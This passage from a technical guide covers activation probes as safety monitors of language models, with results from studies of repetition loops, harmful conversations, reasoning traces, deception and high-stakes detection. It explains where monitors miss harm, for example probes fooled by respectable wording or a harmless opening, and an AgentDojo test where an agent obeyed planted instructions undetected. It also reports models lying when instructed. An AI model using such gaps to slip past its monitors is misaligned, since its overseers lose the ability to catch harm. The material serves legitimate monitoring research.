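| Llama | 100% | 137 tokens before onset | 59% | 20% |
| Mistral | 99% | 108 tokens after onset | 26% | 12% |

On Mistral, the probe detects loops almost perfectly but gives little warning. Even the 26% overstates how well it predicts loops, because alarms placed at random would come before the onset 17% of the time. Random alarms would do so 25% of the time on Apertus and 34% on Llama, so those two probes do seem to pick up a real sign of the coming loop. De Negri and colleagues suggest that this sign may be weak or absent in Mistral until the loop begins.

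On the new sources, programming contests and medical reasoning, the probes still detected at least 96% of loops, but most first alarms came after the onset on all three models. The Apertus figure is based on only 24 loops. Response length may explain part of the drop. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could give some warning just by detecting that the response was long.

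Early warning also gets worse when the operator tolerates fewer false alarms. When only 1% of healthy responses triggered an alarm, the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell to 43% on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral. A service with millions of users would need a false-alarm rate far below 1%.

AUROC does not measure any of this. The probes in the table scored between 0.992 and 0.999, but a rule that fires only when a response reaches the length limit scored 0.999 on every model, and it can never give advance warning. Across 27 ways of training the probe on Apertus, the ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with the ranking by how many of the 256 tokens before the onset the probe flagged. A builder who needs advance warning should therefore mark onsets in the validation data and select the probe by how many of those preceding tokens it flags.

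Two changes did little to make alarms come earlier. Training adapters inside the model more than doubled the share of those 256 tokens that the probe flagged, but hardly changed how often the first alarm came before the onset on test prompts from the same sources. Requiring 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row, with the threshold lowered to keep the same false alarm rate, did not make the first alarm earlier either.

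### Anticipating harm in a conversation

Repetition is an unusually clear failure. Harm in a conversation can build up without any single alarming phrase, for example when a sympathetic reply drifts towards encouraging self-harm. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor meant to fire before such a reply becomes openly harmful. It combines three linear scores:

- A hazard score, trained to predict whether harmful text will begin within a set number of tokens.
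- A support score, trained to recognise safe or calming replies. The monitor subtracts it, so that emotional language alone doesn't cause an alarm.
- A drift score, trained on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. It reads the current activation minus a summary of the prompt's activations.

The monitor smooths the combined score with a moving average that gives the newest token a weight of 0.3. The three scores use only 387 trained weights in total because a fixed projection first shrinks each activation to 128 numbers.

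With Qwen3-8B, the probe-based monitor had an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations whose harm depends on context, and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a text monitor built to run during generation, had 0.683 and 0.822. The uncertainty ranges overlap on both sets. The difference in response time was much clearer, with the probe-based monitor adding 2.3% in one test and the text monitor adding 79%.

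Those AUROCs are computed from the smoothed score at the end of each reply, so they provide little evidence about anticipation. With a smoothing weight of 0.3, the last seven tokens determine about 92% of that score.

In a separate test, the models received harmful requests, and the monitor was scored on whether it fired within 64 tokens. The threshold allowed alarms on at most 10% of safe examples in a calibration set. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor fired on 64% of one set of requests and 68% of another. With a small Gemma 4 model, it fired on 47% and 74%. On average it would have withheld between 24 and 42 tokens of the answer. But every prompt was harmful, and an alarm counted as a success whether the model was about to comply or refuse. Marking where harmful content begins in each answer, as De Negri and colleagues did for loops, would show how many of these alarms came before harmful content.

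### Following a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor more time. A text monitor can read the reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't always match the answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the two differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They used seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and trained probes to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the final answer would be harmful.

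The pooling method made a large difference. Averaged over the seven models and four kinds of training data, AUROC was 0.925 with maximum pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.720 when the probe read only the last token. The last-token score, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on which token the probe read. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* had found the last token best, but on texts of at most 512 tokens.

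The researchers use a running maximum to follow the score through the reasoning. A small neural network turns each activation into a shorter vector, and the program keeps the highest value so far for each entry. After the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 2), for example, it holds (3, 4). Although these maximums never decrease, the final score can, because some of the weights applied to them are negative. The researchers call the series of scores a probe trajectory.

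A second classifier then uses features of the trajectory, such as its trend, variability and level at the end of the reasoning. This helped most where the probe did badly, raising AUROC by 0.217 on average across the 34 combinations of model and data where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70. Some of that gain may come from correcting scores that ranked examples in the wrong order. One probe had an AUROC of 0.307 on a new dataset, and just reversing its scores would have given 0.693. In the cases that matter most, where the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the probe and the second classifier each caught only about 40% at a false positive rate of 5%.

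The researchers also tried to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems, which was harder. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. Trajectory features raised the AUROC by 0.063 on average when the second classifier was tested on a category of MATH problem absent from its training data. For the Qwen and Llama models, however, the benefit disappeared when the researchers trained this classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other.

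Predictions of mathematical errors were almost as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end. This fits the earlier result from Bakker and Louizos, whose probe needed only the first 128 tokens of a solution. Chrabąszcz and colleagues think faulty reasoning is unstable from the start. The probe may instead detect how hard the problem is, which the model can represent before it makes any mistake. An operator could use either signal to send difficult questions to a stronger model, but only instability would show that a particular attempt was going wrong.

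Predictions of harm kept improving as the reasoning went on, and several of the trajectory features require the complete reasoning because they compare its first, middle and last thirds. The natural time to use this classifier is therefore after the reasoning ends and before the answer starts, provided the user can't see the reasoning.

### Log, escalate or stop

How late an alarm can be depends on what the operator does with it.

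| Response to an alarm | Delay it can tolerate | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange for review | Hours or days | A reviewer's time |
| Escalate to a stronger monitor | A second or so, if the output waits | Some computation and a short pause |
| Stop the answer | A few tokens, if the text itself is dangerous | The user loses a legitimate answer |

Logging doesn't require a decision during generation, so the operator can score the finished text with whatever pooling works best. The operator can use the results to find repeated misuse or improve the probe, but logging doesn't change the answer the user has already received.

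If the model writes 50 tokens per second and the second monitor takes half a second to check an exchange, the user sees another 25 tokens unless the server holds them back. Holding them back is acceptable when few exchanges are affected. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 checks by the second monitor and 500 refusals. When the model is about to run a command or send an email, the server can delay the action until the check is complete.

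Stopping leaves the least time, because nobody can take back text that the user has read. In the earlier example, where harmless text scored −3, the smoothed score needed five harmful tokens to cross the threshold. To hide all five, the output would have to lag five tokens behind the model, which is a tenth of a second at 50 tokens per second. The probe on Mistral reacted later, with a median alarm 108 tokens after the onset. At that speed, hiding all the harmful text in even half of those cases would take a lag of about two seconds.

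That delay hardly matters for a repetition loop. The typical Mistral loop ran for nearly 3,700 tokens before it hit the limit, so stopping it after 108 would still avoid most of the wasted tokens. The server could also discard the loop and generate a new answer, or adjust the model's activations to steer it away from the loop, but De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested any of these responses.

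An operator can use all three responses with a single probe by setting three thresholds on its score, the lowest for logging and the highest for stopping. The operator needs to measure how many harmless answers cross each threshold.

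## Testing the probe on data it has not seen

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on validation answers may give 1% or 20% on live traffic. The best guide before launch is a test on held-out data, meaning examples kept out of training and out of every design choice. The steps have to come in this order:

1. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets by group, so that related examples stay together.
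2. Train on the training set, and use the validation set to choose the layer, the probe design and the threshold.
3. Run the finished probe on the test set once.
4. Test it again on data from sources that contributed nothing to training.

### Keeping related examples together

A group is a set of examples with a common origin, such as rewordings of one scenario, texts made from one template, turns of one conversation or the two halves of a minimal pair. If examples from one group appear in both the training and test data, the probe can score well by recognising the group.

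Suppose a builder writes 100 scenarios, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, and has a language model reword each one ten times. A random split of the 1,000 rows puts 800 in training and 200 in the test set. A typical test row then has about seven of its nine siblings in training. Suppose the probe recognises the scenario, and so recalls the label, for 90% of test rows. For the rest it has to rely on what it has learned about harm, which is right 70% of the time. Its test accuracy is

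0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70% = 97%.

If the builder puts 80 whole scenarios in the training set and the other 20 in the test set, recognising a scenario no longer helps the probe, and its accuracy is 70%. Live users will bring new scenarios, so 70% is the better estimate of the probe's accuracy in use.

Near-copies of training examples can be hard to spot when one dataset is made from another. Kramár and colleagues built their long attacks on Gemini from short ones, and found that 1,711 of the 2,147 long prompts contained a request that was already in the training data in its short form. They removed these, which left 436.

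The right way to group examples before splitting them depends on how the data was produced. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) draws its development and evaluation sets from the same sources, but allows no conversation or opening user message to appear in both. This prevents a probe from getting credit for memorizing an opening message, though it can still learn patterns specific to each source.

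### Opening the test set once

Choosing a layer, pooling method, threshold or random seed on the test set inflates the result, as an earlier section showed for choosing the best of 80 layers. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) chose its layer by AUROC on the same harmful prompts it used for the final evaluation. The paper argues that this choice could not have mattered much because AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across the 24 layers of each model. But 0.08 is the difference between 0.90 and 0.98, which is larger than most of the gains from better probe designs.

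McKenzie and colleagues handled a similar choice better. They picked attention pooling because it did best on development data, and kept it as their main probe even after another design scored slightly higher on the test sets.

A builder who changes the probe after seeing a poor test result has turned the test set into validation data, so any further claim requires a new test set. It also helps if the validation and test sets contain different kinds of data, because live traffic will differ from both. For harmless prompts, Kramár and colleagues used only non-coding requests in validation and only coding requests in the test, so they could not tune the threshold to the kind of traffic used for their reported results.

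### Sources absent from training

A grouped split still leaves the same sources on both sides. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much difference this makes. The study combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. Some were harmless, and others were harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, or documents with hidden instructions for the model. Fomin trained a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it in three ways:

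| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of datasets used in training | 0.997 |
| Whole datasets, each left out of training in turn | 0.912 |

The share of harmful-harmless pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8% on unseen datasets. AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165 across the four models that Fomin tested in full.

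One cause is that six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe that recognises the style of the Enron email collection can label all of it harmless without having learned anything about attacks. The problem also affected datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Accuracy on a dataset that was half malicious fell by 25 percentage points when Fomin left it out of training.

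Part of the drop in AUROC may come from pooling scores across probes. Each left-out dataset gets its own probe, and the 0.912 is calculated from all their scores together, though the probes may not share a scale. Accuracy also falls on individual datasets, where only one probe is used, so most of the drop is probably real.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the exercise with 29 datasets. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across left-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. With this much variation, a probe can be nearly perfect on one new source and useless on another. A report should give the result for each source, because an average can hide a complete failure on one.

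### Why AUROC is not enough

Probes with the same AUROC can perform very differently as alarms. In a hypothetical example, probe A scores 90% of harmful exchanges above every harmless one and the other 10% below every harmless one. Probe B scores every harmful exchange above exactly 90% of the harmless ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false positive rate of 1%, probe A catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and probe B catches none.

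Even a probe like A can bury its operator in false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 90 of them:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The table assumes that recall stays at 90% as the threshold gets stricter, but a real probe would catch fewer harmful exchanges in each successive row. Accuracy on a balanced test set does not show what share of a probe's alarms would be false on this traffic. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate is right 94.5% of the time on a balanced set, but over 99% of its alarms on this traffic would be false.

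*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found similar gaps in practice. On the benchmark from McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of positive cases with a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms within 5%, and 74% with one fixed to keep them within 10%.

A second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that a tool-using model reads. The monitor, which read the activations of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, had an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5% threshold, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test data.

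Part of the gap arises because the AUROC is based on single attempts, while the alarm rates are based on whole tasks, each of which the agent attempted ten times. A task counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts raised one. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts, as it does with the length of an answer, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes 40% for a task with ten safe, independent attempts. An operator who reviews whole tasks therefore needs a false alarm rate per task. Gao points out that an ordinary service would run each task once, so the ten attempts were a stress test.

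### How many examples a claim needs

Recall measured on a test set is an estimate of the probe's true recall. If a probe catches 95 of 100 harmful exchanges, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 89% to 98%. At the lower end, it would miss about 11% of harmful exchanges, more than twice the 5% it missed in the test.

Claims about false alarms need much larger samples because the rates are so small. Suppose a probe raises no alarms on 300 harmless exchanges. If its true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate above 1% is unlikely. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance would be about 22%. The test therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.5%.

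In general, if r is the rate to rule out, the builder needs enough cases n to make (1 − r)ⁿ no more than 5%. That takes roughly 3/r cases:

| Claim | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Gao uses the same formula to decide whether there is enough data to set a threshold. One benchmark of web tasks had 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a limit of 10%, so Gao set no threshold, even though the monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

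The numbers in the table are minimums. If the probe raises three false alarms in 3,000 cases, the estimated false alarm rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.3%. The cases also have to be independent. If a builder rewords 100 scenarios 30 times each and the probe scores all versions of a scenario alike, the 3,000 cases provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

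Harmless cases are easy to collect. When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of live traffic is almost entirely harmless, and someone can manually check the few exchanges that raise an alarm. Harmful cases are scarcer, so recall is usually less certain than the false positive rate.

The Gemini study shows how wide the uncertainty can be even in a large project. All but one of the published miss rates on long attacks match multiples of 1/231, which suggests that most of the classifiers were tested on 231 prompts. The rolling-mean probe missed 7 prompts (3.0%) and the AlphaEvolve design missed 11 (4.8%). The 95% intervals are about 1.5% to 6% and 3% to 8%, so this test can't show which design is better on long attacks.

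### Variation between training runs

Confidence intervals of this kind treat the probe as fixed, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

The error bars for Kramár and colleagues' probes show how much the result would change if they trained probes from another 100 seeds and again kept the one that did best on validation data. A prompted text monitor has no seeds, so its error bars reflect only the number of test prompts. A probe could therefore have a narrow error bar because all its seeds give similar results, even if the test set is tiny.

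Changing the split as well as the seed captures more of the uncertainty. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trained its probes on Llama-3.3-70B with ten seeds, reshuffling the data for each. A builder can reshuffle whole groups in the same way, then report the median and the range. Three runs, as in the study by McKenzie and colleagues, are enough to reveal a very unstable probe but give only a rough idea of the spread.

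### Detecting high-stakes conversations

A NeurIPS 2025 study by McKenzie and colleagues is a useful example because its training and test data differ so much. Its probes are trained to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where the text suggests that the model's actions or answers could have serious consequences. A request for medical advice can be high-stakes without being harmful.

The training set contained about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, on the same topic and with the same kind of person. In one pair, for example, teachers and pupils discovered illegal chemical dumping in the high-stakes situation and ran a school compost bin in the low-stakes one. GPT-4o then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send, in four languages, four tones and four lengths. It also rated the stakes of each message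 from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence.

The tests used six existing datasets, which GPT-4o labelled in much the same way. Five were at least partly human-generated, and ToolACE was synthetic. Each was half high-stakes and half low-stakes. Two annotators checked 20 examples from each dataset, and the last column shows how often the annotators agreed with GPT-4o.

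| Test set | Contents | Examples | Mean length in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats with a model, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 89% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harm, several languages | 1,513 | 23 | 75% |
| ToolACE | Conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 | 87% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 | 93% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 92% |
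| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 84% |

Across all six sets, the annotators agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time, so the labels are about as good as one can expect for such a vague target. But a probe that reproduced them perfectly would still often disagree with a human reader. The tests are also easier than live traffic because they exclude ambiguous examples, while an operator has to score everything.

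The probe used attention pooling on a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data but averaged 0.916 on the six external sets. This is further evidence that performance on the training source does not reliably predict performance on new ones. Similar probes on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.913 and 0.887.

For comparison, the researchers asked language models whether each conversation was high-stakes, and fine-tuned smaller ones to classify it. The probe outperformed models with 1 billion parameters and did about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion. Llama-3.3-70B, when prompted as a text monitor, did better than the probe on its own activations. The size of the gap is unclear because the paper gives Llama's average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

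At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm affects a user. These figures are rough because MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes examples, so a single false positive already puts the rate on that dataset above 1%.

In a summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target source raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted 70B model. They did not give the text monitors the same extra training. The new figures also don't measure performance on an unseen source, because the training data now includes examples from the test source. Still, an operator who can label a few hundred real exchanges should probably do so.

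#### The claimed saving

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the attention probe uses six orders of magnitude less computation than a text monitor with 8 billion parameters. They count 16,384 operations per token for the probe and 16 billion for the monitor, about 977,000 times as many.

The operation count for the probe looks like half of what it should be. An attention probe takes two weighted sums per token, each of about 16,000 operations, for a total of about 33,000. The text monitor therefore uses about 490,000 times as many operations as the probe, or about 4 million times as many if the monitor has 70 billion parameters. "Six orders of magnitude" is a fair description, provided the monitored model is running anyway and reading its activations takes no extra compute.

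#### Where the probe fails

The researchers also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. In one, a user asked whether it was wrong to have collected a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classified this as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed. Respectable language lowered the score, so the probe could miss prompts advocating "responsible money laundering". Humour or an innocent opening also sometimes lowered the score of a serious request, as when a user asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

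The researchers wrote these examples to make the probe fail, so the examples show that such errors occur but not how often. Some errors on the ordinary test sets followed a similar pattern. In the mental health posts, the probe raised false alarms on fragments with no context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on long posts that mixed alarming phrases with descriptions of how the writer was coping. In ToolACE, it missed cases whose stakes depended on the setting. For example, looking up a share price is routine unless the model does it for a trading company that will act on the answer.

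Filtering the training data had therefore not removed the influence of individual words. But a simple classifier based on word statistics did far worse than the probe on the external sets, so the probe detects more than vocabulary.

### Calibration

A probe is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that around 80% of the exchanges it scores at about 0.8 are positive. To check this, the builder sorts the test exchanges into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of positives.

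Calibration is separate from ranking. In the ten-exchange example in the first section, halving every score would leave the order unchanged, so the AUROC would still be 0.875. But the highest score would fall from 0.94 to 0.47, and no exchange would reach a threshold of 0.5.

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were poorly calibrated and mostly underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. Calibration was worst on the mental health posts and MTS Dialog. They attribute the MTS Dialog result to having too few examples in each bin. Most of the text monitors were also poorly calibrated.

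If a probe's probabilities are distorted in a consistent way, the builder can easily correct them. The builder uses validation data to fit two numbers, c and d, and replaces z, the score before the sigmoid, with c·z + d. This doesn't change the ranking as long as c is positive, so it can't repair a bad ranking. A correction fitted on data from one source may also be wrong for another.

Calibration also depends on how common the target is. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on balanced data, where a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an exchange is harmful. If only one live exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and the two classes otherwise look as they did in training, the odds for the same score fall to 99 to 9,999, or about a 1% chance that the exchange is harmful.

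None of this matters much to an operator who sets the threshold from the measured false positive rate, because only the order of the scores counts. It does matter when someone reads a score as a probability, uses 0.5 as the threshold by default, or averages scores from two monitors that use different scales.

### Cascades

A cascade runs the probe on everything and passes doubtful cases to a monitor that needs more computation. A false alarm from the probe then leads to some extra computation instead of disturbing a user, so the operator can set a looser threshold for the probe.

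McKenzie and colleagues ranked the test examples by probe score, sent those nearest the median to a text monitor, and then averaged the two scores. This cascade performed about as well when a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B checked only the 40% of examples the probe was least certain about as when it checked every example. More generally, the cascade matched stronger text monitors with a half to a third of their compute.

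Combining the probe with a fine-tuned model of 1 billion parameters worked better than using either alone, even though the model alone did worse than the probe. This suggests that the two made different mistakes. But using a prompted version of the same small model instead made the results much worse, and no cascade beat running the prompted Llama-3.3-70B on every input.

McKenzie and colleagues select doubtful cases near the median score. This works on their test set because half the examples are positive, which puts the median near the boundary between the classes. In live traffic with one harmful exchange in 10,000, the median exchange is harmless, so the text monitor would check exchanges that are clearly harmless. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this rule for deployment. An operator would instead send the highest-scoring exchanges to the text monitor.

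Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for Gemini with two thresholds on the probe's score. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a text monitor. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, was a worse choice than Flash at every cost level.

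The exact figures may not be reliable. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also drew the cost curves by varying the thresholds on test data, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter. The paper gives the share of prompts that Flash checked at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts were equally long, a cost of one fiftieth would imply a share of about 2%.

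#### The cost of one cascade

The average cost of a cascade per exchange is

cost of the probe + share passed on × cost of the text monitor.

Suppose an operator runs Llama-3.3-70B with an attention probe that sends suspicious exchanges to a text monitor, Llama-3.1-8B. The operator handles a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, of which 100 are harmful. The probe sends the monitor 95% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones, or 50,090 in total. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it reads and 1% of the harmless ones.

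| Arrangement | Added computation | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, at the same threshold | 0.00002% | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Text monitor on everything | 11% | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Cascade | 0.6% | 86 | about 500 |

Added computation is measured relative to running the monitored model. The cascade adds a twentieth as much computation as running the text monitor on everything and raises a twentieth as many false alarms, but it misses about four more harmful exchanges. The probe misses five at the first stage, and no second monitor can catch them because it never reads them. The probe in a cascade therefore needs high recall more than it needs a low false positive rate.

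The estimate of 500 false alarms is probably too low. It assumes that the text monitor does as well on the exchanges the probe selects as on ordinary ones, but the text monitor may be more likely to flag harmless exchanges that the probe has also flagged. If it flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, there would be about 2,500 false alarms. The builder should therefore test the whole cascade on held-out data rather than multiply error rates from separate tests.

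### What to demand in a report of probe accuracy

Gao proposes that any claim about an alarm should specify eight things: the target, the information available to competing monitors, which examples count as the same case, when the monitor reads its score, what one alarm covers, the comparison, how the threshold was set, and the cost. A reader who has to decide whether to rely on a probe can turn these and the other points above into a list of demands:

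- What the labels recorded, who or what assigned them, and how often a second labeller agreed.
- How the builder grouped the examples before splitting them, and how many groups, as well as rows, were in each set.
- Which data decided the layer, the design, the threshold and the seed, and how many times the builder ran the test set.
- A separate result for each source, including at least one that contributed nothing to training.
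- Recall at a threshold fixed before the test, together with the false positive rate that this threshold produced on the test data.
- The numbers of independent positive and negative cases behind each percentage, with confidence intervals.
- Whether one alarm covers a token, an answer, a conversation or a task, and how much of the text the probe had read when it fired.
- The median and range over at least ten training runs.
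- The results of a text monitor on the same examples, tuned with similar care and given the same extra training data.
- The expected numbers of true and false alarms per million exchanges, at a realistic rate of harm.
- A calibration curve, if anyone will read the scores as probabilities.
- The cost of the complete system, including any second monitor and the people who review its alarms.
- The exact version of the monitored model, because an update can make the threshold wrong.

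## Checking whether the probe reads the model or only the text

A probe can do well on held-out data without giving its operator any information beyond what is in the text. Activations encode the text the model has read because the model needs it to predict what comes next. A probe for harmful requests can therefore score well by detecting words such as "explosive", as a keyword filter would.

A probe that reads only the text is still adequate for content filtering, and it adds very little compute. If the goal is to detect whether a message asks for help with a weapon, the evidence is in the message itself. Unusual wording will sometimes mislead the probe, but a text classifier trained on the same examples has the same weakness.

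The problem is serious when the probe targets something the text conceals, such as a model deliberately underperforming on a test. The operator wants the probe for the cases that a text monitor misses. If the wording reveals the answer in every test example, a high score does not show that the probe can catch them.

### What a probe could add

A model's weights and the tokens it reads determine its activations, apart from rounding, so anyone with the weights and the complete text could reproduce what a probe reads. A probe can still be useful in two situations. The model may have computed something from the text that a text-only monitor cannot, such as whether a citation is invented. Or the monitor may lack information that shaped the model's behaviour, such as a system prompt it never receives or a habit the model learned in training.

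*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit from August 2026, writes the hypothesis to be tested as

I(a; Y | S) > 0.

Here a is the activation, Y is the label and S is the surface features of the text, such as its vocabulary, sentiment and length. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Among texts with the same surface features, the activations should still help to predict the label. If the surface features already determine the label, I is zero whatever the model represents, and no probe can pass the test on that data.

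### Random labels

A linear probe on activations of width 8,192 has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of 2,000 examples, including a random one, so a perfect score on the training data is not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy on new data could come from memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "run" might always belong to class 7. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels and tested it on new sentences. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's class. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity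 of only 5 points, and memorised words could explain most of its success.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) found that probes then popular for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. More complex probes can memorise more, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends interpreting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity.

When labels apply to whole conversations, a builder can give each scenario and all its rewordings the same random label, then repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of layer. The AUROC on the test set should be about 0.5. If it is higher, rewordings of one scenario probably ended up in both the training and test sets, or the builder chose the layer by its test score.

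*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested 200 random directions, instead of random labels, using the same selection procedure as for the probe. This gave a baseline AUROC of 0.714, presumably because the two classes differed so much that many directions partly separated them, and the selection favoured those directions. The probe's AUROC of 0.952 is still far higher, but it should be compared with 0.714 rather than with the chance level of 0.5.

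Random-label controls cannot show whether a probe relies on wording. Randomising the labels removes their connection with the words as well as with anything hidden in the model, so a keyword detector would also pass these controls.

### A classifier that sees only the words

The direct test for reliance on wording is to train a text classifier on the same labels and split and compare it with the probe. A classifier based on word counts shows whether vocabulary alone is enough to predict the labels. A fine-tuned language model is a stronger baseline, and shows whether the probe improves on a text monitor the operator could use instead.

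The compliance audit applied the easier test to a mass-mean probe on Llama-3.2-1B. Its main dataset describes possible violations in 20 areas of regulation and policy, including European data protection law. Before running any experiments, the researchers decided that the probe had to beat the strongest of several trivial baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 areas. The probe averaged 0.952, against 0.925 for the strongest baselines, but it passed in only 11 areas, one short of the standard. In 14 areas, the strongest baseline was a direction fitted to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, so a large part of detecting violations in this data may be detecting a negative tone.

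The same researchers found that a classifier using only word counts reached AUROCs of roughly 0.90 to 0.98 on four of seven public compliance benchmarks. When they trained the probe and the word-count classifier on ten sources at a time and tested on an eleventh, both averaged 0.728, but they did well on different sources. The probe scored 0.783 on the main compliance dataset, where the word-count classifier scored 0.523, but on a set of questions about legal practice the probe scored 0.549 and the word-count classifier 0.865.

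A text baseline is fair only if it receives the same text as the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to recognise lies by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if a system prompt had told the model to deceive and the model otherwise answered the question correctly. With 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.90 without a hidden layer and 0.98 with one.

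However, the text-based classifiers saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The model had processed that prompt, so its activations could reveal the instruction to lie. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have partly learned to detect this instruction. When the probes used every layer and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original task to 0.67 on lies that arose in other ways. It was 0.49 on one kind, in which pressure from the user's harmful purpose led Llama-3.3-70B to choose a different answer. The text baseline was also weak because it reduced the text to a summary of token counts. A capable text monitor that saw the system prompt would probably have solved the original task easily.

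Another fair comparison is to add the probe to a good text monitor and measure the improvement. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) does this for deception. This comparison is useful because a probe with mediocre accuracy may still catch cases the text monitor misses.

### Removing the passages that give the answer away

If the text baseline does well, the builder can look for the passages it relies on and remove them. Deleting them from the input and rerunning the model is stricter than discarding only the activations at their tokens, which keeps the information that attention has already carried into later tokens.

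Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement, so a training example might end at "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest". This prevents the probe from learning whether the stated fact is true. But activations on the remaining tokens can still reflect the instruction, so the probe may detect the word "deceptive" in the prompt rather than an intention to deceive.

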